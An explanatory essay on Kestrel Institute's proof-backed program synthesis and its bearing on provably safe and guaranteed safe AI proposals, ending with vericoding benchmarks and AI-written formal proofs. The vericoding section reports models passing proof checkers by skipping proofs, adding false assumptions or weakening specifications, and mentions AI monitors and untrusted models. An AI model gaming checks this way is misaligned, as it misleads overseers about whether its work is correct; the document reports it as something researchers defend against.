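# Kestrel Institute's methods and the case for provably safe AI

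## How Kestrel Institute derives programs from specifications

Kestrel Institute is a non-profit computer science research centre in Palo Alto, California. Since 1981, its researchers have worked on a method of making software in which they write a mathematical specification of what a program must do, then transform it into a program in small steps, each backed by a proof. Ideally, the result is code with a proof that it meets the specification. Two papers on AI safety, one by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) and one by David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), propose using the same kind of proof to make powerful AI safe. Neither paper mentions Kestrel, so the connection is a shared idea and not a known influence. Still, Kestrel's researchers have spent more than forty years finding out what it takes to get such proofs for ordinary programs, and anyone who hopes to prove AI safe can learn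 from their experience.

Cordell Green (1941–2025) founded Kestrel Institute, which grew out of Stanford. The IT History Society's *Cordell Green* credits him with the theory behind logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine infers answers. Kestrel lists DARPA (the US Defense Department's research agency), NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Ethereum Foundation among its sponsors and customers. Its main tools developed one from another. Smith's *KIDS* (1990) describes KIDS as a "semi-automatic" system, in which a user directs the design of an algorithm and the machine carries out the operations. Specware followed in the 1990s with a more general mathematical foundation. The current toolkit is APT (Automated Program Transformations).

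A formal specification states, in a mathematical language, what a program must do. In after-the-fact verification, programmers write the program by any means and then try to prove that it meets the specification. Kestrel's researchers do this too, but Kestrel Institute's *Our Research* describes synthesis as the preferred approach. In synthesis, they build the program from the specification through proved steps, so that it is correct by construction. Each step is a refinement, which turns a specification into a more concrete one that preserves all the original requirements. A proof obligation is a statement that a person or software must prove before a refinement counts as valid. A theorem prover is software that helps find these proofs and checks them.

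Developing a program and its proof together has a practical advantage over verifying an existing program. The developers know what properties they intended and can choose designs that are easy to reason about, while a team verifying an existing program has to work out the intended properties from the code and its documentation. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, drew this lesson from eight verified systems, none of them Kestrel's.

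### Specifications, morphisms and proof obligations

Pavlovic and Smith (2003), in *Software Development by Refinement*, set out the mathematics behind Specware. A specification has a vocabulary and some axioms. The vocabulary consists of types, which are names for kinds of thing, and operations on those types. The axioms constrain what the names can mean. Their example, which Douglas Smith, Kestrel's principal scientist, also uses in his slides *Specware Technologies*, is the specification of a partial order. It has one type, E, and one operation, le (for "less than or equal"), which takes two members of E and returns true or false. Three axioms govern le:

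- Reflexivity: le(x, x).
- Transitivity: if le(x, y) and le(y, z), then le(x, z).
- Antisymmetry: if le(x, y) and le(y, x), then x = y.

E is left open here, so it could be, for example, the integers in their usual order or sets ordered by inclusion, where many pairs are not comparable.

A morphism connects an abstract specification to a more particular one. A morphism m from specification S to specification T maps each type of S to a type of T, and each operation of S to an operation of T. Replacing the names in an axiom A of S according to this mapping gives a sentence m(A) in the vocabulary of T. The morphism is valid if m(A) is provable in T for every axiom A of S, so there is one proof obligation per axiom. Every theorem of S then carries over to T without further proof, because any proof in S starts from the axioms and can be translated line by line into a proof in T.

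Suppose S is the specification of a partial order, T is the specification of the integers, and E maps to the integers and le to ≤. We can then prove the three obligations by reading x ≤ y as "y = x + k for some non-negative integer k".

| Axiom | Obligation about the integers | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | x ≤ x | x = x + 0 |
| Transitivity | if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z | y = x + j and z = y + k give z = x + (j + k) |
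| Antisymmetry | if x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x = y | y = x + j and x = y + k give j + k = 0, so j and k are both 0 |

The obligations rule out incorrect maps. Suppose someone maps le to "divides" instead. Divisibility is reflexive and transitive, but it is not antisymmetric, because 2 divides −2 and −2 divides 2, so the map is not a morphism.

A morphism used as a refinement represents a design decision. Each specification allows a set of possible implementations, and a refinement shrinks that set. A derivation is a chain of refinements, S0 → S1 → … → Sn, from the requirements to a specification concrete enough to translate into code, at which point one implementation is left. Pavlovic and Smith note that a derivation that ends in code also shows that S0 was consistent, because a specification with contradictory axioms has no implementations.

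### Combining refinements

Refinements combine in sequence, so if S1 preserves everything in S0, and S2 preserves everything in S1, then S2 preserves everything in S0. Smith's *Generating Programs plus Proofs by Refinement* relies on this to connect the final code to the initial specification. Refinements also combine side by side, which probably matters more for large programs. *Specware* (Anton, 2001) gives an example with passwords.

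Suppose a program must store a set of passwords. One derivation, perhaps reused from another project, refines sets to sequences and then to the lists of a programming language. Another refines passwords to natural numbers and then to integers. Specware combines the two to refine sets of passwords to sequences of natural numbers and then to lists of integers, so nobody has to design a representation specifically for sets of passwords.

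Kestrel combines specifications mechanically by computing their colimit, a construction from category theory. Given several specifications, and morphisms that mark what they share, the colimit pools their vocabularies, merges the names that stand for the same thing, and collects the axioms, translated into the combined vocabulary. In the password case, the specification of sets leaves its element type open, and the colimit merges that type with the type of passwords.

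The obligations in this example are less trivial than those for the integers. A set has no order, so {a, b} and {b, a} are equal, but the lists [a, b] and [b, a] are not. If sets become arbitrary lists and equality stays equality, an axiom about sets becomes false for lists. One remedy is to allow only ordered lists without duplicates, so that each finite set corresponds to exactly one list. *Isomorphic Data Type Transformations* (Coglio and Westfold, 2020) mentions this as a common case. The remedy requires an order in which any two elements are comparable, which ≤ provides once passwords are integers.

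### APT, ATC and the trusted base

Specware's users sent their proof obligations to separate theorem provers, whereas APT works inside the theorem prover ACL2. ACL2 is also a programming language, so it can hold the specification, the program and the theorem that connects them. An APT transformation takes a function and produces a new function and a proof of how the two relate, for instance that they always give the same result. ACL2 checks the proof, according to Kestrel Institute's *Automated Program Transformations*.

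One of these transformations makes a recursive function tail-recursive, which means roughly that it can run as a simple loop. For example, the factorial function is defined by f(0) = 1 and f(n) = n × f(n − 1). The looping version carries a running product a, with g(0, a) = a and g(n, a) = g(n − 1, a × n). The theorem to prove is that f(n) = g(n, 1) for every n. It holds because multiplication is associative and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. If subtraction replaces multiplication, the two versions can give different results: at n = 2 the original gives 2 and the loop gives −2. Coglio, McCarthy and colleagues (2022), in *Syntheto*, call required facts like associativity "applicability conditions", and the user may have to prove them. A mistake in the transformation software is less worrying. Kestrel Institute's manual, *APT*, explains that the tools cannot introduce an inconsistency on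 their own because ACL2 must accept their results.

*A Proof-Generating C Code Generator for ACL2 Based on a Shallow Embedding* (Coglio, 2022) describes ATC (ACL2 To C), which handles the remaining step from ACL2 to a language that industry uses. ATC recognises ACL2 functions that already mirror C constructs and translates those, whereas the more typical design translates the prover's language into the target language. The user first transforms the program into this C-like form inside ACL2, which can verify the transformations. ATC then translates the result into C and generates a proof that the translation is correct. Combining this proof with the APT proofs gives one proof that runs from the specification to the C code.

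Even such a proof has a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof's guarantee to hold. For Specware, this included the code generator. Smith says the guarantee holds only if the translation to code preserves the definitions, and lists code generators, compilers and the underlying machine as concerns. ATC removes the code generator from the trusted base, leaving ACL2, the specification, the mathematical model of C used in the proof, the C compiler and the hardware.

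Fisher and colleagues write that in 2011 the programming-language researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs in C compilers after testing them with random programs. Some were in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. These bugs were in a front end that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. The tests found no bugs in CompCert's middle section, where every other compiler tested had them.

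### The applied record

The most detailed figures for Kestrel's proofs come from its networking work. HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) was a DARPA programme to build vehicle software that remote attackers could not break into. In *High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems*, DARPA asked for tools to synthesize code from specifications, along with machine-checkable proofs. According to Kestrel Institute's *HACMS Project*, Kestrel's part was to derive an implementation of TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocols, in Specware, with proofs for the theorem prover Isabelle.

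*Generating Proof-Carrying Code for the UDP Protocol*, by Green, Kimmell and colleagues, gives measurements from what looks like the same effort, though it does not name the programme. Proof-carrying code is software delivered with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification, so the recipient can run a checker instead of trusting the supplier. UDP is a simple protocol for sending packets. The team specified it as a list of cases. For example, a normal packet joins the queue of the program waiting for it, and a packet with no recipient may trigger an error message. A transformation then merged the cases and emitted an Isabelle proof as it did so. It would turn "if A and B, do α", "if A and not B, do β" and "if not A, do γ" into "if A, then (if B then α else β), else γ". More than twenty further small steps led to C code.

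| Lines of text | Receiving a packet | Sending a packet |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 740 | 2,200 |
| Metaprogram that steers the derivation | 500 | 1,067 |
| Generated C | 220 | 955 |
| Generated Isabelle proof | 9,300 | more than 20,450 |

It took 1,240 lines of input to produce 220 lines of C for receiving a packet. The benefit of this extra work was the proof, which had about 42 lines for each line of C. That is close to the ratio for seL4, an operating-system kernel with 10,000 lines of C and about 480,000 lines of proof. Proving seL4 correct took 11 person-years, according to Fisher and colleagues, whereas Specware generated the UDP proofs. This comparison favors Specware a little, because its proofs were incomplete. Smith (2014) reported in *Generating Proof-Carrying Code for the UDP protocol* that the transformations could emit proofs only for the first half of the sequence. The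 resulting C ran in the Linux kernel, but no proof yet connected it to the specification.

Fisher and colleagues credit HACMS's more famous result to other groups, among them Data61, Galois, Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota. These groups rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter. A team of professional hackers then had six weeks with the full source code and could not break in. In a later round the hackers started with complete control of an unverified part of the system, which ran a camera application, and still could not disturb the flight controls. DARPA's *HACMS* describes a repeat of this test on a Boeing helicopter in flight, with two pilots on board. The programme assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle, and the researchers verified only selected parts and properties. Within those limits, the result is strong evidence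 that code with proven properties can withstand determined attackers, though it supports Kestrel's own method only indirectly.

Refinement looks far more productive in scheduling. In the 1990s Kestrel used KIDS to develop an airlift scheduler for the US Air Force, with about 24,000 lines of generated code. Smith says the developers re-derived it more than 100 times as it evolved, with the user making about a dozen design decisions each time. In one of Smith's examples, Planware, a later tool that generates only schedulers, turned an 890-line model into 88,000 lines of Common Lisp. Anton reports that the Kestrel scheduler took 3 to 8 minutes to schedule 10,000 item movements, while two other systems took 2.5 hours and 36 hours. All these figures come from Kestrel, and none is a defect rate. The airlift code also seems to have come without a checked proof. Smith wrote after that project that,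 as far as he knew, nobody had implemented the automatic composition of proofs for general-purpose design.

There is one real comparison of defects in software built with Specware and software built conventionally. The US National Security Agency commissioned the same small system, a badge reader with a PIN pad for a building entrance, from two contractors. One used Specware, and the other used a conventional process officially rated as highly mature. Both had the same budget, schedule and requirements, in which the agency had planted two faults. *Producing More Reliable Software* (Widmaier, Smidts and Huang, 2000) reports the results of 7,000 tests on each product. Counting only critical failures, the Specware program had a reliability of 0.77 per transaction and the conventional one 0.56, against a target of 0.99. The Specware team took 557 hours and the conventional team 762.

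The Specware team did no theorem proving, so this result is not evidence for proof. The team dropped that stage after a bug in Specware's code generator delayed the work. Its advantage came from its work on the requirements, where it spent 178 hours compared with the other team's 83 and found the planted faults that the other team missed. Widmaier and colleagues estimate that the reliability of its software could have reached 0.98 if the team had documented and removed two errors it found during that review. I would not put much weight on the exact numbers, because each team did only one project, and one team had two developers while the other had a staff of seven.

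Green and Westfold (2001), in *Experiments Suggest High-Level Formal Models and Automated Code Synthesis Significantly Increase Dependability*, put more weight on them. They suggest that Kestrel's methods might cut error rates by a factor of 2 to 20. The top of that range makes sense only with the hypothetical 0.98, since the measured failure rates, 44% and 23%, differ by a factor of just under two. In their other experiment, they counted dependencies, places where a change in one part of a program affects another, in a sorting program, a chess problem and a transport scheduler. The generated code had two to five times as many as the specification. If dependencies cause most errors, an assumption Green and Westfold call oversimplified, people should make fewer errors when they change the specification instead of the code.

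Some Specware users did complete proofs. Motorola used the tool for the kernel of a cryptographic chip that it released in 1998. The kernel keeps users with different security clearances apart on one machine, and Anton reports that Motorola proved its security to the NSA. Kestrel Institute's *What is Specware?* also lists a family of concurrent garbage collectors, which reclaim unused memory while a program runs, but gives no sizes or defect counts.

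### What people still had to supply

Choosing the refinements is creative work. In the routine that Pavlovic and Smith describe, a developer picks a general pattern from a library and shows how the problem fits it, and the machine then computes the refined specification. Showing the fit is the hard part. Sorting fits the divide-and-conquer pattern in at least two ways, one leading to mergesort and the other to quicksort, and no universal sorting algorithm covers both. Pavlovic and Smith thought it unlikely that a general method for automating this step exists. Planware avoids the problem by handling only schedulers, a domain narrow enough that experts could fix the sequence of choices once, when they wrote the generator.

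People also had to work on the proofs. A transformation can generate its own proof only after someone has worked out why that kind of step is correct and programmed the argument into it. As of 2014, Kestrel had done this for half of the UDP sequence. Users may still have to deal with applicability conditions themselves, which takes some training. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that there were fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide.

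Smith says the buyer and developer have to turn a mixture of informal and semi-formal notes on what various stakeholders need into a formal specification that both accept. In his diagram of the Specware process, property-preserving refinements lead from the specification to the code, but the line from the requirements to the specification is labeled a "semiformal link". Green and Westfold blame most of the Specware program's critical failures in the badge-reader trial on how the team had interpreted one timing requirement. Even with the wrong interpretation, the team could have proved that the code matched the specification. Attempting a proof might still have helped, because Widmaier and colleagues think theorem proving could have exposed faults and inconsistencies in the requirements.

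## What the AI safety proposals ask of mathematical proof

Kestrel's proofs concern programs that people set out to write, such as a packet handler. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using the same kind of proof to constrain artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. If a harm is provably impossible, the AI's intentions and who is using it matter much less.

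Their plan comes to five steps:

1. AI discovers an algorithm or a body of knowledge, usually through the training of a neural network.
2. People write a formal specification, with help from AI.
3. AI generates code intended to meet the specification.
4. AI generates a proof that the code meets it.
5. Hardware checks the proof and runs the code only if the proof is valid.

Steps 2 to 4 produce proof-carrying code. George Necula proposed the idea in the 1990s for modest properties such as type safety, which means roughly that a program never mistakes one kind of data for another. Tegmark and Omohundro think it can now go much further, because machine learning can find proofs too complex for people. In 2023 they considered steps 3 and 4 the hard ones, though language models can now do both for many benchmark problems. Like Kestrel's researchers, they think it is often better to create the code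 and the proof together.

For step 5 they propose "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification before allowing it. A DNA synthesizer would not make a sequence without a proof of safety, and a graphics chip would not run uncertified code. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones, and a contract could stop them at each stage. Other contracts would control how people change the rules, for instance by requiring a vote. All makers of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to build in the checks, so the plan needs global regulation as well as mathematics.

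### Why the final program would not be a neural network

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy under this plan will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. They call this view controversial and base it on the difference between learning a computation and running it. Networks learn well because small changes to their parameters produce small changes in their error, so training can improve them a little at a time. A search through all possible Python programs can't make gradual progress in this way. But a trained network is only one way to carry out a computation, and they expect ordinary code to carry out the same computation about as fast.

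Someone still has to extract the algorithm from the network. The AI might write down what it has learned, as a physicist writes down how objects fall. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that this could require AGI-level intelligence, in which case the method would arrive too late. They propose instead that a second AI examine the inside of the trained network, which would automate mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers.

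*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023) describes a small demonstration in which Tegmark and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers. An automated tool then extracted the algorithm the network had learned as Python code. They moved this code into Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, and proved that it adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data.

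This shows that extraction can work when there is a short algorithm to find. It is weak evidence about language models, because addition has a short algorithm and an exact specification, and nobody has either for conversation. Tegmark replied in the same talk that most of a large model's parameters store facts, so the part that needs a proof may be fairly small. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) also conjectured that more intelligent networks will be able to export a larger fraction of what they know.

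### Why a short checker can be enough

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Checking a proof only requires going through the steps in order, but finding one means searching a space that grows exponentially with the proof's length. If each symbol is a 0 or a 1, there are 2⁴⁰ candidates of length 40, about a trillion. Splitting the problem into two lemmas with proofs of length 20 leaves 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ candidates, about two million. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that language models will be good at finding such splits.

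Their example of a checker is for Metamath, a system in which people write proofs from the usual axioms of set theory. The checker is about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. AI may write the code and the proof, but not the checker. People need to understand only the checker and the specification, even if the code and proof are too long for anyone to read.

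The trusted base is larger than those 300 lines because, as with Kestrel's C code generator, it also includes a mathematical model of the programming language. Goldhaber and Omohundro acknowledge in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024) that tools like Dafny need an accurate account of both the programming language and the desired behaviour.

### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

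Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is probably the only way to control AGI. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which concerns first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics. By the theorem, if a statement cannot be proved from a set of axioms, it is false in at least one structure that satisfies those axioms. They add that even the largest computers have finitely many states, and conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. They argue that a powerful AI may find that way and that a malicious one will use it.

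A fully described machine with finitely many states has either a proof of safety or a possible violation, and showing this does not require Gödel. In principle, one could list every state that the machine can reach under any input. If the list contains an unsafe state, the path to that state is the violation. Otherwise, the list proves that the machine is safe. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Nobody could list that many states, and there may be no shorter proof. Failing to find a proof is therefore only weak evidence that the system is unsafe.

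The restriction to finitely many states is essential. Suppose a program with unlimited memory searches for a contradiction in the axioms of set theory and does harm only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is safe, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no proof from those axioms can show that it is. Because there is no such proof, there is a model of the axioms in which the search succeeds, but only after a "number" of steps larger than every ordinary number, which no real run of the program could reach.

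A physical machine raises a different problem, because a proof applies to a description of the machine, and the description can be wrong in two ways. It can leave out things the machine does. For example, repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. If the description assumes that bits change only when the program writes to them, the proof of safety can be valid even though the real machine fails. The description can also include things the machine never does, which cautious engineers often prefer, but then there may be no proof for a machine that is safe.

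The completeness argument therefore holds for a formal model and does not by itself extend to the physical system. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists what else a proof depends on, including "a correspondence between the formal artifact and the deployed system". Physics, measurement and careful manufacturing have to support that correspondence, and a proof checker cannot confirm it. Tegmark and Omohundro accept part of this, since one of their open problems is how to bound the error when a computation stands in for a physical system. But in his 2023 talk, Tegmark described the goal as making harm "impossible according to the laws of physics", which claims more than the theorem supports. Goldhaber and Omohundro have the more careful goal of showing that an adversary with specified capabilities cannot push a system into a specified unsafe state.

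Tegmark and Omohundro's second argument is better and does not depend on Gödel. If a system is safe but nobody has written down a proof, people have to rely on evidence that it is safe, and an intelligent adversary can fake evidence but not a valid proof. This argument is also limited, because evidence is still needed to show that the model matches the machine, and some of that evidence comes from sensors that an attacker could hack.

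### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the model an explicit part of the guarantee. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the 17 authors, and the 2023 plan is one member of the family of approaches that the paper defines. A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. It should cover every future effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, include too much rather than too little.
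- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. It should encode the risks that society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
- A verifier provides the guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

Without a world model, a proof can cover only the relation between a program's inputs and outputs. That was enough for Kestrel's UDP work, but not for a requirement such as "do not injure anyone", which concerns what happens after the output.

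An appendix gives the definition in terms of functions. Let A be the set of actions, S the set of world states and O the set of observations. Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions over X, and P(X) is the set of subsets of X.

| Component | Function | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy π | (O × A)* × O → Δ(A) | Takes the history of observations and actions and gives a probability for each next action |
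| World model m | S × A → P(Δ(O × S)) | Takes a state and an action and gives a set of distributions over the next observation and state |
| Safety specification ψ | Π × M → [0, 1] | Gives a score to each pair of policy and world model |
| Verifier V | Π × M → P([0, 1]) | Computes or estimates that score |

Let Π be the set of all policies and M the set of all world models. A system with policy π in Π counts as guaranteed safe under a world model m in M if the verifier's output, V(π, m), lies in a permitted set. For example, suppose ψ is the lowest probability, over everything the world model allows, that a day passes without harm. If the rules require ψ to be at least 0.999 and the verifier returns the interval from 0.9999 to 1, the system passes.

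The world model returns a set of distributions because its makers may not know how likely something is. If they cannot put a probability on what a person will do next, for instance, they can include every behaviour they cannot rule out. The verifier has to account for all of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how errors in the world model weaken a proof's guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, even with a correct proof, this bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

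They rank verifiers by the strength of the guarantee:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests, from ad hoc ones to standard sets and randomised templates |
| 4–5 | Automatic generation of inputs that might cause a failure, at level 5 with a view of the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever, at level 7 aimed at likely failures first |
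| 8 | The same, plus a bound on how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which can be a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people can rely on a small checker. A complete Kestrel derivation with proofs checked by ACL2 would reach level 9, but its world model would contain little more than the rules of C.

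### Three uses of proof, and where Kestrel's method fits

Both papers allow more than one use of proof. Developers could replace a network with proved code, check a network's outputs before they take effect, or prove properties of the network itself.

Kestrel's method closely matches replacement, because it already covers steps 2 to 4 of the 2023 plan. The main difference is that a developer chooses the refinements at Kestrel, while in the plan an AI would find both the code and the proof. Kestrel's method also has no step for extracting an algorithm from a trained network.

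Two examples in the 2024 paper are especially close to services that Kestrel offers. One is translating code from C to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. A language model would write the translation, and a proof would show that the two programs are equivalent and that the new one has none of the specified kinds of vulnerability. The other is replacing legacy software with verified versions. An AI would infer what the old code was meant to do, settle the specification with the people concerned and synthesize a new program. In *Your DARPA-Ready Formal Methods Partner*, Kestrel offers verified transformations that harden code or change its language, and checks that existing code is equivalent to a specification.

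Translating C into Rust and inferring the purpose of old code both require judgement. If the C program has a security hole, an exactly equivalent Rust program has it too, so someone must decide which behaviour to preserve. An AI that infers the purpose of old code may mistake a bug for intended behaviour. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) describes a $5 million DARPA award to four universities for verified translation from C to Rust with the help of language models.

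If developers check outputs instead, nobody has to understand the network, and none of its outputs take effect until a verifier approves them. Dalrymple and colleagues add that such a system needs a trustworthy backup, because shutting down the controller of a moving car is not safe. Kestrel's method partly fits this use. Kestrel advertises "verified monitors / wrappers for AI systems", and refinement could produce a monitor that provably enforces a given rule. Judging whether the rule prevents harm requires the world model, and critics doubt that anyone can make that judgment for the largest threats (*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*).

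Proving properties of the network itself has little in common with refinement, because a trained network has no record of justified design decisions like the one a derivation provides. Dalrymple and colleagues point to a separate literature on neural network verification, which often covers only restricted kinds of network and specifies their behaviour in terms of inputs and outputs. Kestrel's closest work is its after-the-fact verification.

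Neither paper names or cites Kestrel, even when discussing similar work. The 2024 paper has a paragraph on "correct-by-construction program synthesis", citing Alur and colleagues (2013) and Abate and colleagues (2020). The paragraph describes encoding a specification as logical constraints and having an automated solver, instead of a developer, find a program that satisfies them. The 2023 paper traces its approach to a 2018 talk by Tegmark, a 2013 paper by Omohundro and a talk that Omohundro gave in May 2023. In *Provably Safe AGI* (2023), a note on that last talk, Omohundro calls current alignment methods important but too "soft". Tegmark and Omohundro draw on Necula's proof-carrying code, seL4 and Dafny for the technical side.

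### A machine that nobody can enter without credentials

Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues list building such a computer among the tasks that do not need complex specifications. Building one would be a good test of how much refinement can do.

A simple specification is that if a user's session is open, someone has earlier entered that user's password. The proof is by induction. The property holds when the machine starts, because no session is open. The developer must then show that each operation preserves it. The login operation does, because it opens a session only if the input equals the password. Password resets and remote maintenance need their own proofs, and if the developer leaves either out of the specification, the proof doesn't cover it.

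The next refinement stores a hash h(p), a scrambled version of fixed length, in place of the password p, as well-designed systems do. The system accepts an input c if h(c) = h(p), so the developer must prove that if h(c) = h(p), then c = p. This is false, because there are more possible inputs than hashes and some inputs must share one. The developer can complete the proof by weakening the specification to "someone has entered an input with the right hash", but the specification then allows entry with a wrong password that has the same hash. Whether an attacker could find one depends on the attacker's computing power, so the developer needs a model of the attacker before the derivation reaches code.

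Suppose the remaining steps succeed and end in C, with a proof for each. Some ways into the machine are now closed and others are not:

| Way in | Does the software proof rule it out? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake in the login logic | Yes | Nothing beyond the trusted base |
| An oversized input that overwrites memory and skips the check | Yes, if the model of C covers memory errors | An accurate model and a correct compiler |
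| Guessing a random six-digit PIN | No | A limit on attempts; three tries succeed 3 times in a million |
| Flipping bits in the memory chip | No | A model of the hardware that includes such faults |
| Opening the case and reading the disk | No | A model of what the attacker can physically do |
| Stealing a password or bribing its owner | No | A model of people, or a different specification |

A thief who enters a valid password does not violate the specification. For physical attacks, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest hardware that erases its secret keys when it senses tampering. They want a proof that such a device detects every physically possible attack, which they list as an open problem. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into some formally verified systems through the hardware.

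The part that refinement can prove is still valuable, because a remote attacker has no physical access to the machine and may be able to attack only its software. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) stresses that proofs connect an implementation to its specification, not the specification to the world. But it also recounts that a researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI asked for someone to make sure that SSH was not broken. The researcher's plans depend heavily on SSH, a standard program for logging in to remote machines.

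## Getting AI to write the code and the proof

Kestrel's derivations needed people who could choose refinements and write proofs that a theorem prover would accept, which few people can do. The two safety proposals rely on AI to do this work. In this task, which researchers call vericoding, a person supplies a formal specification, and a language model writes the code and a proof that the code meets the specification.

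### Propose, check and try again

A typical task in *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) is to write a function that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification defines the value of such a list and requires the result to contain only 0s and 1s and to have a value equal to the sum of the inputs' values. The model must supply the method for carrying digits.

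Their software sends the model a file with gaps for the code and the proof, fills the gaps with the model's answer and runs a proof checker. If the checker rejects the file, the software returns the error messages to the model, which can then change the code, the proof or both. For most tasks, the model had five attempts.

Every proof must pass the checker, so a wrong one wastes only computing time. Developers could even use a model they suspect of inserting security holes, as long as the specification rules those holes out.

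Researchers have to prevent the model from passing the proof checker without proving that the code does what was asked. A model can skip a proof by using commands meant for proofs the user will finish later. It can also add a false assumption, from which anything can be proved, or weaken the specification until every program meets it. Bursuc and colleagues scanned the answers for such tricks and blocked changes to the specifications.

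The loop cannot catch a wrong specification. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, so the checker will accept the proof. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful answers, they found that in roughly a quarter of them the model had proved something other than what people intended, because about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from other languages.

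### How often it succeeds

The figures in Tegmark's 2025 talk come from this benchmark. It has 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed the quality checks. Success rates for vericoding were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust (through a verification tool called Verus) and 27% in Lean, a theorem prover popular with mathematicians. A task counted as solved if any of nine models solved it, so a user of one model would have seen much lower rates.

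| Language | Tasks | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Rust, with Verus | 2,166 | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 2,361 | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to supply more of the steps. Verus is harder than Dafny partly because it also deals with machine details, such as numbers too large for their storage. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models did poorly in Lean because most of their Lean training was on mathematics.

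Tegmark also reported that automatic verification had improved from 68% to 96% in a year. This task is easier because the code already exists and the model only has to get it through the verifier. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 68% is one model's score on 782 Dafny programs in June 2024, while the 96% again combines several models. The best single model in 2025 scored 89%, so the single-model failure rate still fell from 32% to 11%, a large improvement for one year.

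Most of these tasks need fewer than 100 lines. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) instead tested AI agents on whole software projects. The researchers translated parts of 43 real projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in all, and gave the agents 90 minutes for each project. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. A project counted as complete only if the agent proved every specification, because an unproved one may hide a bug.

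Ye and colleagues found that the failures clustered. The unproved specifications in a project tended to depend on the same few missing invariants, which are properties that every operation preserves. If failures were spread at random, an agent with an 87% success rate would complete an average project, which had 63 specifications, about once in 5,000 tries. Specifications that needed long chains of supporting lemmas were also much harder to prove. The test predates the models behind the newest mathematical results, so current agents would probably complete more projects.

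Ye and colleagues also found that they could catch some bad specifications by letting an agent submit a proof that no program satisfies a specification, or that several specifications contradict each other. These proofs exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. They cannot expose a specification that is too weak, like the one for sorting, because some programs do satisfy it. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) notes that most vericoding systems still rely on people to spot such specifications, and favours testing each one before anyone writes code for it. For the sorting program, a tester could check whether the specification accepts an empty list as the answer for [2, 1].

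### Very long proofs

In mathematics, AI has already written formal proofs far longer than any person could check by reading. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which the company's Claude model wrote in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

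Two months later, a team of 1,000 Claude agents proved it again in 28.7 hours, with no researcher directing them. Their proof was one-seventh the length of the first. Martin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that the agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions they needed and 47 lemmas from the first proof. The second run shows how fast agents can now complete a proof once someone has worked out its main steps.

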